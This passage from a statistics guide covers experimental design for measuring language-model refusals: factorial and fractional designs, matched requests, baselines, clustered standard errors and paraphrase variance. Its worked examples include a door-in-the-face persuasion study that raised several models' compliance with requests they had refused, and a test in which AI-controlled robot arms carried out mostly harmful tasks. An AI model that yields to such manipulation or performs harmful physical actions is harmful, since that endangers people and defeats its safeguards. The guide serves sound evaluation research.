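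Changing one factor at a time also gives no information about interactions. A fifth cell in which all three features change together would give a rough check. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which ran all 27 combinations of three prompt factors with three levels each, defines the relevant quantity as

*I* = *Y*(all) − (*Y*(base) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃),

where *Y*(all) is the result when all three features change, *Y*(base) is the baseline result and each Δ is the effect of one change made alone. For the running example this is 70 − (10 + 30 + 10 + 10), or 10 points. The paper calls the quantity a three-way interaction, but it also includes interactions between pairs of factors. Here the whole 10 points come from purpose and autonomy, which the researcher could not discover from the five cells.

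Varying one factor at a time is the right choice for a company that already uses a particular prompt and wants to know what each proposed edit would do to it. An effect averaged over prompts that nobody will use would be less relevant. A full factorial is better for a general claim about what makes a model refuse, and with three two-level factors it is hardly more work. If the prompt is a template with one slot per factor, the researcher writes six sentences, two for each slot, and software combines them into eight prompts.

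### An effect that disappears in the average

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models and crossed three factors. The *label* was whether the prompt named the experiment. The *domain* was either the textbook version of the task or an invented version with the same structure. The *persona* was a sentence describing the model as agreeable, one describing it as disagreeable, or no such sentence.

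One experiment asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups. The textbook version grouped people by whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky. The invented version used a coin flip to assign them to groups with nonsense names. The model often refused. The table gives the percentage of refusals in each cell, out of 160 replies.

| Groups | Experiment named | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
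|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Invented | No | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Invented | Yes | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Without a persona, naming the experiment raised refusals by 9.4 points for the painting groups and lowered them by 9.4 points for the invented groups. Naming it therefore had an average effect of zero, and the interaction is 18.8 points. A researcher who had used only one kind of group would have missed that the direction of the effect depends on the kind of group. If the replies were independent, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about 7 to 30 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because the replies come from repeated runs of a small number of items.

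Crossing the factors did not fix problems with the wording of individual levels. The agreeable persona "values group harmony highly" and the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". Bose acknowledges that this wording overlaps with several of the behaviours under study. For example, in a test of whether models repeat a group's wrong answer, the agreeable sentence comes close to an instruction to do so. When the prompt named the textbook version of that test, adding the sentence raised conformity in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.4% to 46.2%. The model may have been following an instruction rather than simulating a personality.

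The overlap explains the refusals less convincingly, because both personas reduced them even though their descriptions are nearly opposite. Perhaps any assigned identity would have the same effect. Bose suggests testing this with a persona that has only a name. The domain factor has a similar weakness, because each domain uses one fixed scenario and the two group scenarios differ in how people joined as well as in familiarity.

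### How a half fraction can invent an effect

In a half fraction, the researcher runs half of the possible combinations. The four cells A, C, F and H from the introduction are a poor choice, because purpose and autonomy always change together in them. A better half keeps every pair of factors balanced. To construct it, the researcher codes "safety", "itself" and "alone" as +1 and "general", "another" and "with a user" as −1, then sets autonomy in each cell to the product of the other two numbers.

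Suppose the true refusal rate is 20% everywhere, except that it is 60% when the purpose is safety and the affected model is the one writing the examples. Autonomy has no effect at all. These are the four cells and their true rates:

| Cell | Purpose | Affected model | Autonomy | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety (+1) | Itself (+1) | Alone (+1) | 60% |
| D | Safety (+1) | Another (−1) | With a user (−1) | 20% |
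| F | General (−1) | Itself (+1) | With a user (−1) | 20% |
| G | General (−1) | Another (−1) | Alone (+1) | 20% |

The researcher estimates the effect of autonomy by subtracting the average for the two cells with a user from the average for the two cells without one:

- Alone (A and G): (60 + 20) / 2 = 40%
- With a user (D and F): (20 + 20) / 2 = 20%
- Apparent effect of autonomy: 40 − 20 = 20 points

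The model works alone in exactly the cells where the product of purpose and affected model is +1. The researcher's estimate for autonomy is therefore the main effect of autonomy plus half of any interaction between those two factors. Purpose has an effect of 40 points when the affected model is the writer and no effect otherwise, so the interaction is 40 points and adds 20 points to the estimate.

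The same four cells give effects of 20 points for purpose and 20 for the affected model, which are the correct averages. The researcher sees three equal effects and might conclude that each feature independently adds 20 points. That conclusion fits all four cells exactly, so collecting more replies in them could not reveal the mistake.

Running another cell, such as B, could show that the three features don't each add 20 points. If they did, the refusal rate in B would be 40%, but the true rate is 60%, the same as in A. The researcher could also run the whole missing half. In that half, the refusal rate averages 20% in C and E, where the model works alone, and 40% in B and H, where it works with a user, so the apparent effect of autonomy is −20 points. Averaging the estimates from the two halves gives zero, the same as the full factorial.

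When interactions are small, the error is small too. In the running example, the half fraction gives effects of 35 points for purpose, 15 for autonomy and 15 for the affected model. The full factorial gives the same effects for purpose and autonomy, but 10 points for the affected model. The extra 5 points are half of the 10-point interaction between purpose and autonomy.

### When a fraction is worth the risk

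A half fraction gains the researcher little with three factors and 80 replies. Each main effect still compares 40 replies with 40, as in the full factorial, and the researcher still writes the same six sentences. A fraction makes more sense when each additional cell takes a lot of work or computing time. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the construction and training of small language models. Testing all 32 combinations would have required 32 training runs before any repeats, so the researchers ran a balanced set of 16 and repeated each with a second random seed. The largest improvements mostly added up, and some smaller interactions appeared with both seeds. A refusal experiment has similar demands if each cell needs a separate simulated workplace or many hours of agent activity.

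Fractions also become safer as the number of factors grows. A design's *resolution* describes which effects can share estimates. The half fraction above has resolution III, so main effects can share their estimates with two-factor interactions. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that main effects and two-factor interactions do not share estimates with one another in a resolution V design. With five two-level factors, a researcher can get resolution V from 16 cells by setting the fifth factor to the product of the other four. Each main effect then shares its estimate only with a four-factor interaction, which is usually small. Five replies per cell give 80 replies in total, and every main effect still compares 40 of them with the other 40.

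Sometimes there are too many combinations to run them all. *TCARD* (2026) tested 15 optional instructions that might improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. Switching each one on or off gives 32,768 prompts. The researchers considered only prompts with exactly three of the instructions, which left 455, and ran 21 of them on the same 200 problems. An experiment like this can identify promising instructions, but it has too few prompts to estimate the 105 possible interactions between pairs. A second, smaller factorial should therefore test the promising instructions.

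A researcher can also cross the most important factors fully and vary the others in only a few of the resulting combinations. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, did this when using models to classify messages from economics experiments. They crossed different amounts of background and instruction, but varied formatting, role descriptions and wording only for the shortest and fullest prompts. This let them see whether presentation mattered more when the prompt contained little information. In the running example, a researcher worried about the template's phrasing could write a second version and use it in cells A and H. Those two extra cells would be enough to show a large effect of phrasing, but not whether phrasing changes the effect of each factor.

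Other combinations make no sense as prompts. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) crossed five kinds of justification for breaking a rule, including a control with no justification, with 19 types of authority that might impose the rule. The paper excluded seven combinations as implausible. All seven involved an authority that had no right to make the rule, an idea that does not fit, for instance, a contract one has agreed to. A model would probably react to the absurdity of such a prompt, so it is better to leave the cell empty than to fill it for symmetry. The remaining cells contain between 5 and 53 cases, however, so overall averages would mix the effect of the justification with that of the type of authority. A fairer comparison of two justifications uses only the authority types that have cases for both and gives each type equal weight.

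### Matched versions of the same request

Researchers also choose whether to use the same requests in every combination of factors. In a matched design, they write each request in every version and compare the versions of that request. Some requests are much more likely to be refused than others, but this cannot bias the comparison, because every request contributes equally to each version.

With 80 replies and one factor, the researcher could write 40 requests, each in a safety version and a general version. This is a good design when only one feature matters and the conclusion should apply to many requests. The researcher learns nothing about autonomy or the affected model, because both stay at one level throughout. A full factorial can also use matched requests. Writing ten requests in all eight versions also takes 80 replies, and each main effect compares 40 replies with the other 40.

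Jordan used matched pairs to test whether refusal depends on who benefits from a request. Each request had one version that benefited others and one that benefited the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to each version four times and refused 74.8% of the time when others benefited and 76.5% when the user did. Of the 88 pairs that could be compared, 56 had the same refusal rate in both versions, 15 had more refusals when others benefited, and 17 had more when the user did. The 95% interval for the difference is −10.7 to +6.8 points, which is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

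RefusalBench, the biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues, extends the idea from pairs to sets of three. In May 2026 the researchers tested 19 models on its 141 prompts, with five replies to each. The prompts form 47 sets covering eight kinds of computational task, mostly in protein design. A set might contain requests for proteins that bind to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin on the United States list of dangerous biological agents. Across 18 of the models, the refusal rate was 20.0% for benign targets, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones.

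The matching rules out differences in the kind of task. The researchers also checked that prompt lengths did not differ significantly between levels and that no technical keyword appeared in only one level. These checks are useful but fairly weak, because with 47 prompts per level a test can miss a modest difference in length, and a word that appears in all three levels can still be more common in one.

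The example prompts that Weidener and colleagues publish also differ in more than risk. The benign prompt mentions drug design, names the software ESMFold and asks for a protocol. The dual-use prompt mentions a research programme, names RoseTTAFold and asks for a methodology and tighter binding. It also explicitly identifies the target as a toxin and a listed agent. A comparison within this one set would therefore confound several features. Over 47 sets, the incidental differences average out if they occur equally often at each level of risk, but a small experiment with three or four sets could not rely on that.

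The average also hides large differences between models. As the risk increased, Grok 4.20's refusal rate rose from 3.0% to 54.0% and then to 81.7%, while Kimi K2.6 refused over 90% of prompts at every level. Both results come from a single system prompt. The researchers also tested four other system prompts with five models on 36 of the prompts. The overall refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three, mostly because one system prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt. Matching the requests doesn't make the result more likely to hold under a different system prompt.

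If a researcher selects requests that a model has refused, the model may answer some of them on a new attempt by chance, and this can be mistaken for an effect of rewording. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. The models refused none of the four new attempts for 263 of the rewritten requests. Jordan estimated from the earlier refusal rates that about 29 requests would have had the same result without rewriting, so chance explains little of the change. However, the study did not include paraphrases that still asked for usable material, so part of the change could be due to the rewriting itself.

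### Choosing what to compare with

Jordan's main experiment, on the door-in-the-face technique of following a refused large request with a smaller one, shows that the choice of a comparison condition can determine the conclusion. Jordan tested nine models with 60 small requests for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about known problems. The larger version asks the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees. Each small request appeared in four conditions, with ten conversations per condition for each model:

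- *Direct*: the small request is the whole conversation.
- *Door-in-the-face*: the larger version comes first, and the model's reply stays in the conversation.
- *Warm-up*: a harmless factual question on the same topic comes first, such as what services advertising agencies offer.
- *Unrelated refusal*: a large request on another topic comes first.

The table gives the percentage of small requests that each model answered in three of these conditions, followed by the technique's effect relative to each possible baseline. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

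| Model | Direct | Warm-up | Door-in-the-face | Effect against direct | Effect against warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 | +55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 | +32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 | +32.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 | +13.5 |
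| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 | +39.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 | +8.3 |

Compared with asking directly, the technique worked on four Claude models and backfired on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with the warm-up, the technique seems to work on all nine models. Jordan counts five models for which using the warm-up as the baseline would change the conclusion. The effect changes sign for Haiku, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Gemini models, and goes from unclear to large for GPT-5 mini.

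The cause is the warm-up, which lowered compliance on every model. Haiku answered 29.8% of the direct requests but only 0.3% after a harmless question. Its door-in-the-face rate of 13.8% falls between the two, so the technique appears to raise compliance when compared with the warm-up but lower it when compared with the direct request. The effect against the warm-up equals the effect against the direct request minus the effect of the warm-up. For Haiku, that is −16.0 − (−29.5), or +13.5 points.

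A warm-up control opens with a question the model answers, so both conversations have two user messages. It is the right baseline for testing whether a refused request works better than an answered question as an opening. To test whether an opening helps at all, the comparison should be with the direct request. An experimenter who adds a control message to a refusal experiment should therefore also run a condition without it, to find out whether the control has an effect of its own.

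The unrelated-refusal condition tests whether an earlier refusal on any topic has the same effect as one on the same topic. On all nine models, compliance was higher after a refused request on the same topic than after one on another topic, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. The models refused the opening request about equally often in both conditions. Each small request followed five different unrelated ones, so no single odd pairing could explain the difference. Compared with asking directly, an unrelated refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 and clearly lowered it on five other models.

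These conditions amount to a two-by-two design with one empty cell:

| Topic of the earlier message | Model refuses it | Model answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the small request | Door-in-the-face | Warm-up |
| Different | Unrelated refusal | Not run |

On GPT-5 mini, for instance, an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance from 45.8% to 33.0%. The refusal may have made the model more cautious, or the sudden change of topic may have caused the drop. Jordan points out that a harmless question on an unrelated topic would separate the two explanations. It would also help interpret the advantage of staying on topic. If topic continuity also raised compliance after an answered question, the advantage would not be specific to retreating from a larger request.

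The results also depend on the kind of request. On refusals drawn from public benchmarks, the technique did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested, and the estimated change for Opus 5 was −13.3 points. Most of those requests were for usable material rather than an opinion.

### Building the versions

The following steps apply to any of these designs. Most of the work comes before the first reply that counts.

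1. **Write one template.** Give each factor its own slot and keep the order of the slots and all other text the same. The researchers behind *TCARD* did this with their 15 instructions, so that two prompts differed only in which ones they contained.

2. **Change one feature per slot.** For the purpose, the safety sentence could be "I will use the examples to make a model less inclined to resist shutdown." The general sentence could end with "misread fractions" instead. A more obvious choice, "better at mathematics", would turn a reduction into an improvement and so change the tone as well as the purpose.

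3. **Match length and tone.** Both sentences above have 14 words and the same structure. If two levels cannot have the same length, the researcher can make length a factor. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) did so in a test of different roles for a model, with long and short prompts and precise and vague descriptions of the role, so that neither feature would be confused with the effects of interest.

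4. **Ask blind readers what else changed.** Show two or three people the versions side by side, in random order, without naming the factor. Ask them to list every difference and to say which version sounds more urgent, formal, difficult or harmful. They should also look for details that give the model a separate reason to refuse. Pattison and colleagues used a model to reject such cases, for example when a user planned to get around an unfair rule by forgery. Software can help in other ways too. Çelebi and Penczynski checked that their shortened prompts kept a list of key terms and stayed close to the original in a numerical measure of meaning. A high similarity score is no substitute for readers, however, since one word can change the tone of a prompt and barely affect the score.

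5. **Randomise the order in complete batches.** In the running example, a batch contains one request from each of the eight cells in random order, and the experiment consists of ten batches. If the provider changes the model halfway through, every cell then has about the same number of replies from before and after the change. This is slightly safer than shuffling all 80 requests at once, which can leave a cell with most of its replies on one side. Such changes are enough of a concern that *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, sent the same prompts to four models in May and again in July to measure them.

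6. **Start a new conversation for every reply.** When the earlier messages are themselves the factor, as in Jordan's study, each new conversation should contain the whole sequence for its condition and nothing from any other trial.

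## Requests, paraphrases and repeated replies as the sample

After writing the versions of a prompt, the experimenter decides how many different requests to use and how many replies to collect for each. In the running example, 100 replies to each version of a single request would show fairly precisely how a safety purpose affects replies to that request, but would reveal little about other requests for training examples.

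In Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment, the effect varied widely between requests. On Claude Opus 5, the effect of first refusing a larger request averaged 36.5 points, with a standard deviation of 31.2 points between items after Jordan removed the variation caused by chance differences between replies. Items one standard deviation below and above the average therefore have effects of about 5 and 68 points. The effect varied this much even though the items were unusually alike, since all 60 came from one template. A researcher who tested a single item could have concluded that the technique barely works or that it works extremely well, and collecting more replies to that item would have made either conclusion look more certain.

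### The variance of an average effect

Suppose a researcher shows each of *I* items in two versions and collects *R* replies to each version. For every item, the researcher subtracts one refusal rate from the other, then averages the *I* differences. The variance of this average (the square of its standard error) is

variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / *R*) / *I*.

- The *between-item variance* measures how much the true effect differs from one item to another. An item's true effect is the difference the researcher would find with unlimited replies to it. For Opus 5 this variance is 31.2², or about 973 squared points.
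- The *within-item variance* measures the noise in a difference between single replies, one to each version of the same item. If the model refuses the two versions with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂), averaged over the items. It is largest when both probabilities are 50% and zero when the model always gives the same outcome.

Adding replicates reduces only the within-item part of the variance, while adding items reduces both parts. Jordan found that with 60 items, the half-width of the 95% interval (the distance from the estimate to either end) fell from 12.9 points with one replicate to 8.6 with ten. By the formula, it would still be about 7.9 with unlimited replicates. With ten replicates, going from 10 items to 60 reduced the half-width from 19.4 points to 8.7.

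Miller works through a similar case for a single average score. If the items' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the within-item variance is twice the between-item variance. Collecting two replies per item instead of one then reduces the total variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds.

In a matched design, the between-item variance measures how much the effect differs between items, not how much the refusal rate does. The model might refuse one item 90% of the time and another 20%, but if a safety purpose adds 10 points to both, this variance is zero and replicates are as useful as new items. Gemini 3 Flash was close to this case, with a standard deviation in the effect of only 7.0 points between items, compared with 24.6 to 35.5 on the other eight models. A researcher can find out which case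 applies by running a pilot with at least two replies to each version of each item. With only one reply, the researcher can't separate differences between items from noise.

### Three ways to spend 600 replies

Jordan collected 600 replies per condition on each model, ten to each of 60 items. The half-width of 12.9 points with one replicate implies a within-item variance of about 1,630 squared points. With that value and the between-item variance of 973, the formula gives the precision of other ways to divide the 600 replies. The figures below are calculated under a normal approximation, not measured in experiments.

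| Items | Replies per item and condition | Half-width for requests of this kind | Half-width for these items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | ±25 points | ±3 points |
| 60 | 10 | ±8.5 points | ±3 points |
| 600 | 1 | ±4 points | ±3 points |

The last column leaves out the between-item variance, so it depends only on the total number of replies. The ±25 points for six items is too narrow, because six items give a poor estimate of how much items vary. Using a *t* distribution, which allows for this, widens the interval to about ±33 points.

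Writing 600 good requests may cost far more than collecting the replies. If one new item costs as much as *k* pairs of replies, the most efficient number of replicates is

*R* = √(*k* × within-item variance / between-item variance).

With Jordan's variances and *k* = 20, this is about six replies per version. The number is close to one if an item requires no more resources than a pair of replies.

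A model can help write the items, but they need checking. When Jordan gave a model a written description of the requests needed, only 10% of its items were usable, meaning that Opus 5 refused them at least sometimes. When the model saw examples of requests that Opus 5 had refused and answered, 70% were usable. The usable share fell to 22.8% when each item had to combine a different institution and accusation. Varied items may take more attempts to produce, but 60 near-copies of one request would provide less information than 60 distinct requests.

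The same arithmetic applies to the 80 replies in the running example. If the researcher writes ten items in all eight versions, each item has four replies for each purpose, and the half-width for the effect of purpose is about 23 points. With 40 items in only two versions, it is about 16 points. These estimates are rough because they use Jordan's variances, which may be too large or too small for a different effect.

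Rerunning an experiment on the same items also adds only replicates. In a pilot on Claude Haiku 4.5, Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique on 25 borderline requests for opinions or explanations and found that compliance rose by 11.2 points. A second run gave 12.0. Because it used the same 25 requests, the interval stayed at about −3 to +27 points, and the close agreement between the runs is not strong confirmation of the effect. Pooling 39 such cases from five models gave a smaller estimate of 6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +17.7.

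### Replies that barely vary

A model can give identical replies when a request is repeated. At default settings, 23.3% of pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol replies to the same item in the same condition matched exactly. The figure was 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and below 0.7% for each of the other seven models. Jordan takes this as a sign of nearly deterministic sampling, but the requests asked for a single pick, so some replies may have matched because they were short.

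If the model always refuses a prompt, the within-item variance for that prompt is zero, and dividing it by *R* changes nothing. A hundred refusals then provide hardly more information than one. The researcher can detect this early by collecting a few replies per item and checking how often the outcome changes. Identical outcomes are a reason to use the remaining budget for new items.

Lowering the temperature to zero can create this problem. In Miller's example, where probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one reply per item, the total variance is 1/4 at either setting. More replies per item would reduce it at the ordinary temperature but not at zero.

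### The design effect and clustered standard errors

A researcher who treats all 600 differences in the table as independent will calculate a half-width of about 4 points for every design. For six items of 100 replies, that is about a sixth of the correct value for requests of this kind. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering increases the variance compared with the same number of independent observations. For items with *m* observations each, it is

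1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two observations on the same item. It equals the between-item variance divided by the sum of the two variances. In Jordan's data each observation is the difference between a pair of replies, one from each condition, and ρ is about 973 / (973 + 1,630), or 0.37.

With ten pairs per item, the design effect is 4.4, so 600 pairs give as much information as about 137 pairs from separate items. With 100 pairs on each of six items, the design effect is 38, and the 600 pairs give as much information as about 16. Even unlimited replies to those six items could not raise that figure much above 16.

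The formula is convenient for planning, but it assumes equal numbers of observations per item. For analysing results, Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which estimates the correlation from the data:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here *n* is the number of observations, *s̄* is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different observations *i* and *j* on the same item. If two observations are both above average or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If observations on the same item are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

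The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, the ratio was 1.9. Miller counts ten versions of each MGSM question, so the design effect formula implies a ρ of about 0.28.

A simpler method gives nearly the same answer when every item has the same number of replies. The researcher calculates one difference per item and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √*I*. This needs no separate adjustment for the number of replies, because noise in the item averages already increases the standard deviation. Both methods become unreliable with only a handful of items.

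### One hundred trials of five tasks

RoboHarm, a test that the robot-evaluation company Robocurve published in September 2026, is an extreme example of clustering. Three AI systems controlled real robot arms, and each received five dangerous instructions 20 times each. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 trials of a task to stab a baby doll. It refused none of the 80 trials of the other four tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or a power bank into water. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports one refusal in those 80 trials, but also says that all 20 of the model's refusals were on the doll task. *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, also puts all 20 on the doll task, so zero is very probably correct.

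The overall refusal rate is 20 in 100. The outcome never varied within a task, so ρ is 1 and the design effect is 20. For a claim about dangerous tasks in general, the 100 trials therefore provide only as much information as five independent observations. The clustered standard error is about 18 points, and with only five tasks even that is probably too small. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be 4 points and the interval would run from about 12% to 28%. The 20% mostly reflects the choice of tasks, since a test with two stabbing tasks and three others might have produced 40%.

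Twenty refusals in 20 trials support a narrower claim, that the refusal rate for this doll task, in this wording, is between about 83% and 100%. They do not show why the model refused, because, as Tom's Hardware points out, this was both the only instruction that named a violent act and the only scene with a human-like target. Repeating the same trial another hundred times would not help distinguish between these two explanations.

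With the same 100 trials, Robocurve could have run 20 tasks five times each. Some tasks could have paired a violent word with an ordinary object, such as stabbing a cushion, and others could have paired a neutral word with the doll, such as placing it in boiling water. Using several tasks of each kind would also show whether a refusal depended on one scene. According to ČT24, the researchers acknowledge that they used a single sentence per task and do not know whether another wording would have led to refusals.

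### Are the items a sample or the whole population?

The wide intervals above assume that the items represent a larger population of requests. Psychologists have disputed this kind of assumption for decades. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised language experiments that tested a limited set of words but drew conclusions about words in general. Researchers usually treated the participants as a random sample and the words as fixed. Clark argued that the words were a sample too, so a statistically significant result might not hold for a different set.

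In 2014, Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd showed that if the number of stimuli stays the same, adding participants raises power only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%. The variance formula implies a similar limit for refusal experiments, because increasing *R* does not reduce the between-item variance divided by *I*.

The main objection to treating items as random is that researchers rarely draw them at random. They write the items or select those that suit the experiment. Jordan kept a candidate only if Opus 5 refused it at least once in four attempts. At best, therefore, the 60 items represent requests that follow one template and that Opus 5 sometimes refuses. Jordan calculates the intervals by resampling items but claims nothing about persuasion beyond this family of requests.

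This objection limits the population but does not justify ignoring the variation between items. We can reasonably interpret the wider interval as showing how much the result might change if the researcher produced new items by the same procedure, but not by a different one. The procedure is therefore part of the estimand, and a reader needs to know how the researcher wrote and selected the items.

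Sometimes the items are the whole population of interest. A company might have six requests that every new model must answer before release, and want to know whether a new system prompt makes the model refuse them. Then only the within-item variance matters, and 600 replies per condition give a half-width of about 3 points. The company can claim that the system prompt raises refusals on those six requests, but not that it raises refusals in general. The simplest form of the running example has a single item, so it supports only this kind of claim.

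In an intermediate case, the company has a list of 200 requests and tests 60 chosen at random. The list is the population, and because the sample includes 30% of it, the between-item variance counts for only 70% of its usual value. With ten replies per item and Jordan's variances, the half-width is about 7.4 points instead of 8.5.

Even in a study with a very large number of conversations, how far the results extend to new requests depends on how many distinct requests the study uses. Jordan cites a preregistered study by Lennart Meincke and colleagues (2026) that tested seven principles of persuasion in 126,000 conversations. Suppose an experiment on this scale has 3,000 conversations in every cell but only six target requests, with 500 conversations for each. With Jordan's variances, the half-width is about 1.4 points for those six requests but still about 25 points for new requests of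 the same kind, as it was with 600 conversations.

### Paraphrases

The wording of a request also adds variance. In the experiment on legal authority described in the introduction, rewording the lawyer's statement noticeably changed how often one model refused. A researcher who uses only one wording cannot tell how much of an effect depends on that wording.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied this problem in simulated consumer surveys. They had ten models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes and asked whether each would buy a product that a customer had mentioned. To measure false alarms, they divided 50 paraphrases of a sentence about buying sneakers into two groups and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group. Both groups described the same product, so a valid test at the 0.05 threshold should find a difference about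 5% of the time.

The *sign test* counts how many shoppers favour each option and compares the split with what fair coin tosses would produce. With 50 simulated shoppers, it found a difference in 31% to 72% of cases, excluding one model that always answered "yes". The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes into account the size of each shopper's preference, had a similar problem.

Both tests treat the shoppers as independent. But a paraphrase that makes sneakers sound attractive does so for many shoppers at once. Fifty shoppers who lean the same way because of one phrase provide far less evidence than 50 independent choices. Adding shoppers made false alarms more frequent because the test's estimated uncertainty shrank while the number of paraphrases stayed the same.

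Helm and Priebe also give a proof that the sign test fails. If *N* shoppers choose independently and neither option is better, the number favouring the first option has a variance of *N*/4. A shift shared by all shoppers makes their choices positively correlated, so the true variance is larger and the test produces too many false positives. The proof covers only the sign test, and the evidence against the Wilcoxon test comes from the data.

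There is a difficulty in the proof. In the model it uses, the probability that shopper *i* says yes to paraphrase *j* of the two messages is

logit(*p*ᴬ) = logit(*p*ᵢ) + *u*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

logit(*p*ᴮ) = logit(*p*ᵢ) + β + *u*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, β is the real difference between the messages, *u*ⱼ is the paraphrase's shift for all shoppers, and εᵢⱼ is its additional shift for one shopper. Both messages have the same shifts, so their probabilities are identical if β is zero. The large failure therefore seems to occur only when the two options have different paraphrases, as in the sneaker data. An experimenter can avoid much of the problem by using every paraphrase in both conditions and changing only the factor.

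Matching does not remove the variance completely, because a factor may have a larger effect in one wording than in another. Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats the paraphrase, not the shopper, as the unit. For a refusal experiment in which all items share a few templates, the steps would be:

1. For each template, calculate the difference in refusal rate between the two conditions, averaged over all items and replicates.
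2. Average these differences over the templates.
3. Reverse the sign of each template's difference at random and calculate the average again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the factor has no effect, each template's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so reversing the signs of the differences shows what results chance can produce. With 50 shoppers, this permutation test gave false alarms in 2% to 8% of cases, close to the intended 5%. The test needs at least six templates to reach a p-value below 0.05, because five have only 32 combinations of signs, which makes the smallest possible p-value 2/32, or about 0.06.

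A shared template limits precision in the same way as a small number of items. If *T* templates each appear with every item, the variance of the average effect is roughly

between-item variance / *I* + between-template variance / *T* + within-item variance / (*I* × *R*).

*R* is the number of replies per item and condition across all templates, and the formula leaves out any effect specific to one item in one template. Suppose the prompt factor's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between templates. With 60 items, ten replies and one template, the half-width rises from 8.5 points to about 21. Splitting the ten replies across five templates reduces it to about 12. Adding items that use the same template does not reduce the variance due to the template.

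In the survey data, too, adding paraphrases raised power more than adding repeated answers. With Ministral 14B, 50 shoppers and five paraphrases, the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots 49% of the time, whether each shopper answered each paraphrase 5 or 20 times. With 20 paraphrases and 5 answers to each, the rate was 100%. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, since five paraphrases allow so few combinations of signs that the p-value can fall below 0.05 only through chance in the random reversals.

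Paraphrases of one request sample only wordings of that request, so they cannot replace new items. If a researcher words each item differently, both the request and the wording vary across items. The two versions of each item should be identical except for the factor being tested. Calculating one difference per item then accounts for the variance from both requests and wordings.

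## How many replies each cell needs

Whether ten replies per cell are enough depends on the comparison. The 80 replies in the running example provide fairly good evidence about the effect of the training's purpose, but they are far too few for most claims that compare two particular cells or involve an interaction. The calculations below treat replies as independent unless stated otherwise. This is correct if every reply answers a different request, or if the claim concerns a single prompt. Otherwise, the researcher also needs to correct for clustering.

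### What one cell can show

If a model refuses in three of ten replies, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 65%, three or fewer refusals would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at a true rate of 7%, three or more would be equally rare. If the model refuses in none of the ten replies, the interval still extends to 31%, because a model that refuses 31% of the time has about a 2.5% chance of answering ten times in a row.

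| Replies | Interval if 30% are refusals | Upper limit if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% to 65% | 31% |
| 20 | 12% to 54% | 17% |
| 40 | 17% to 47% | 9% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 4% |

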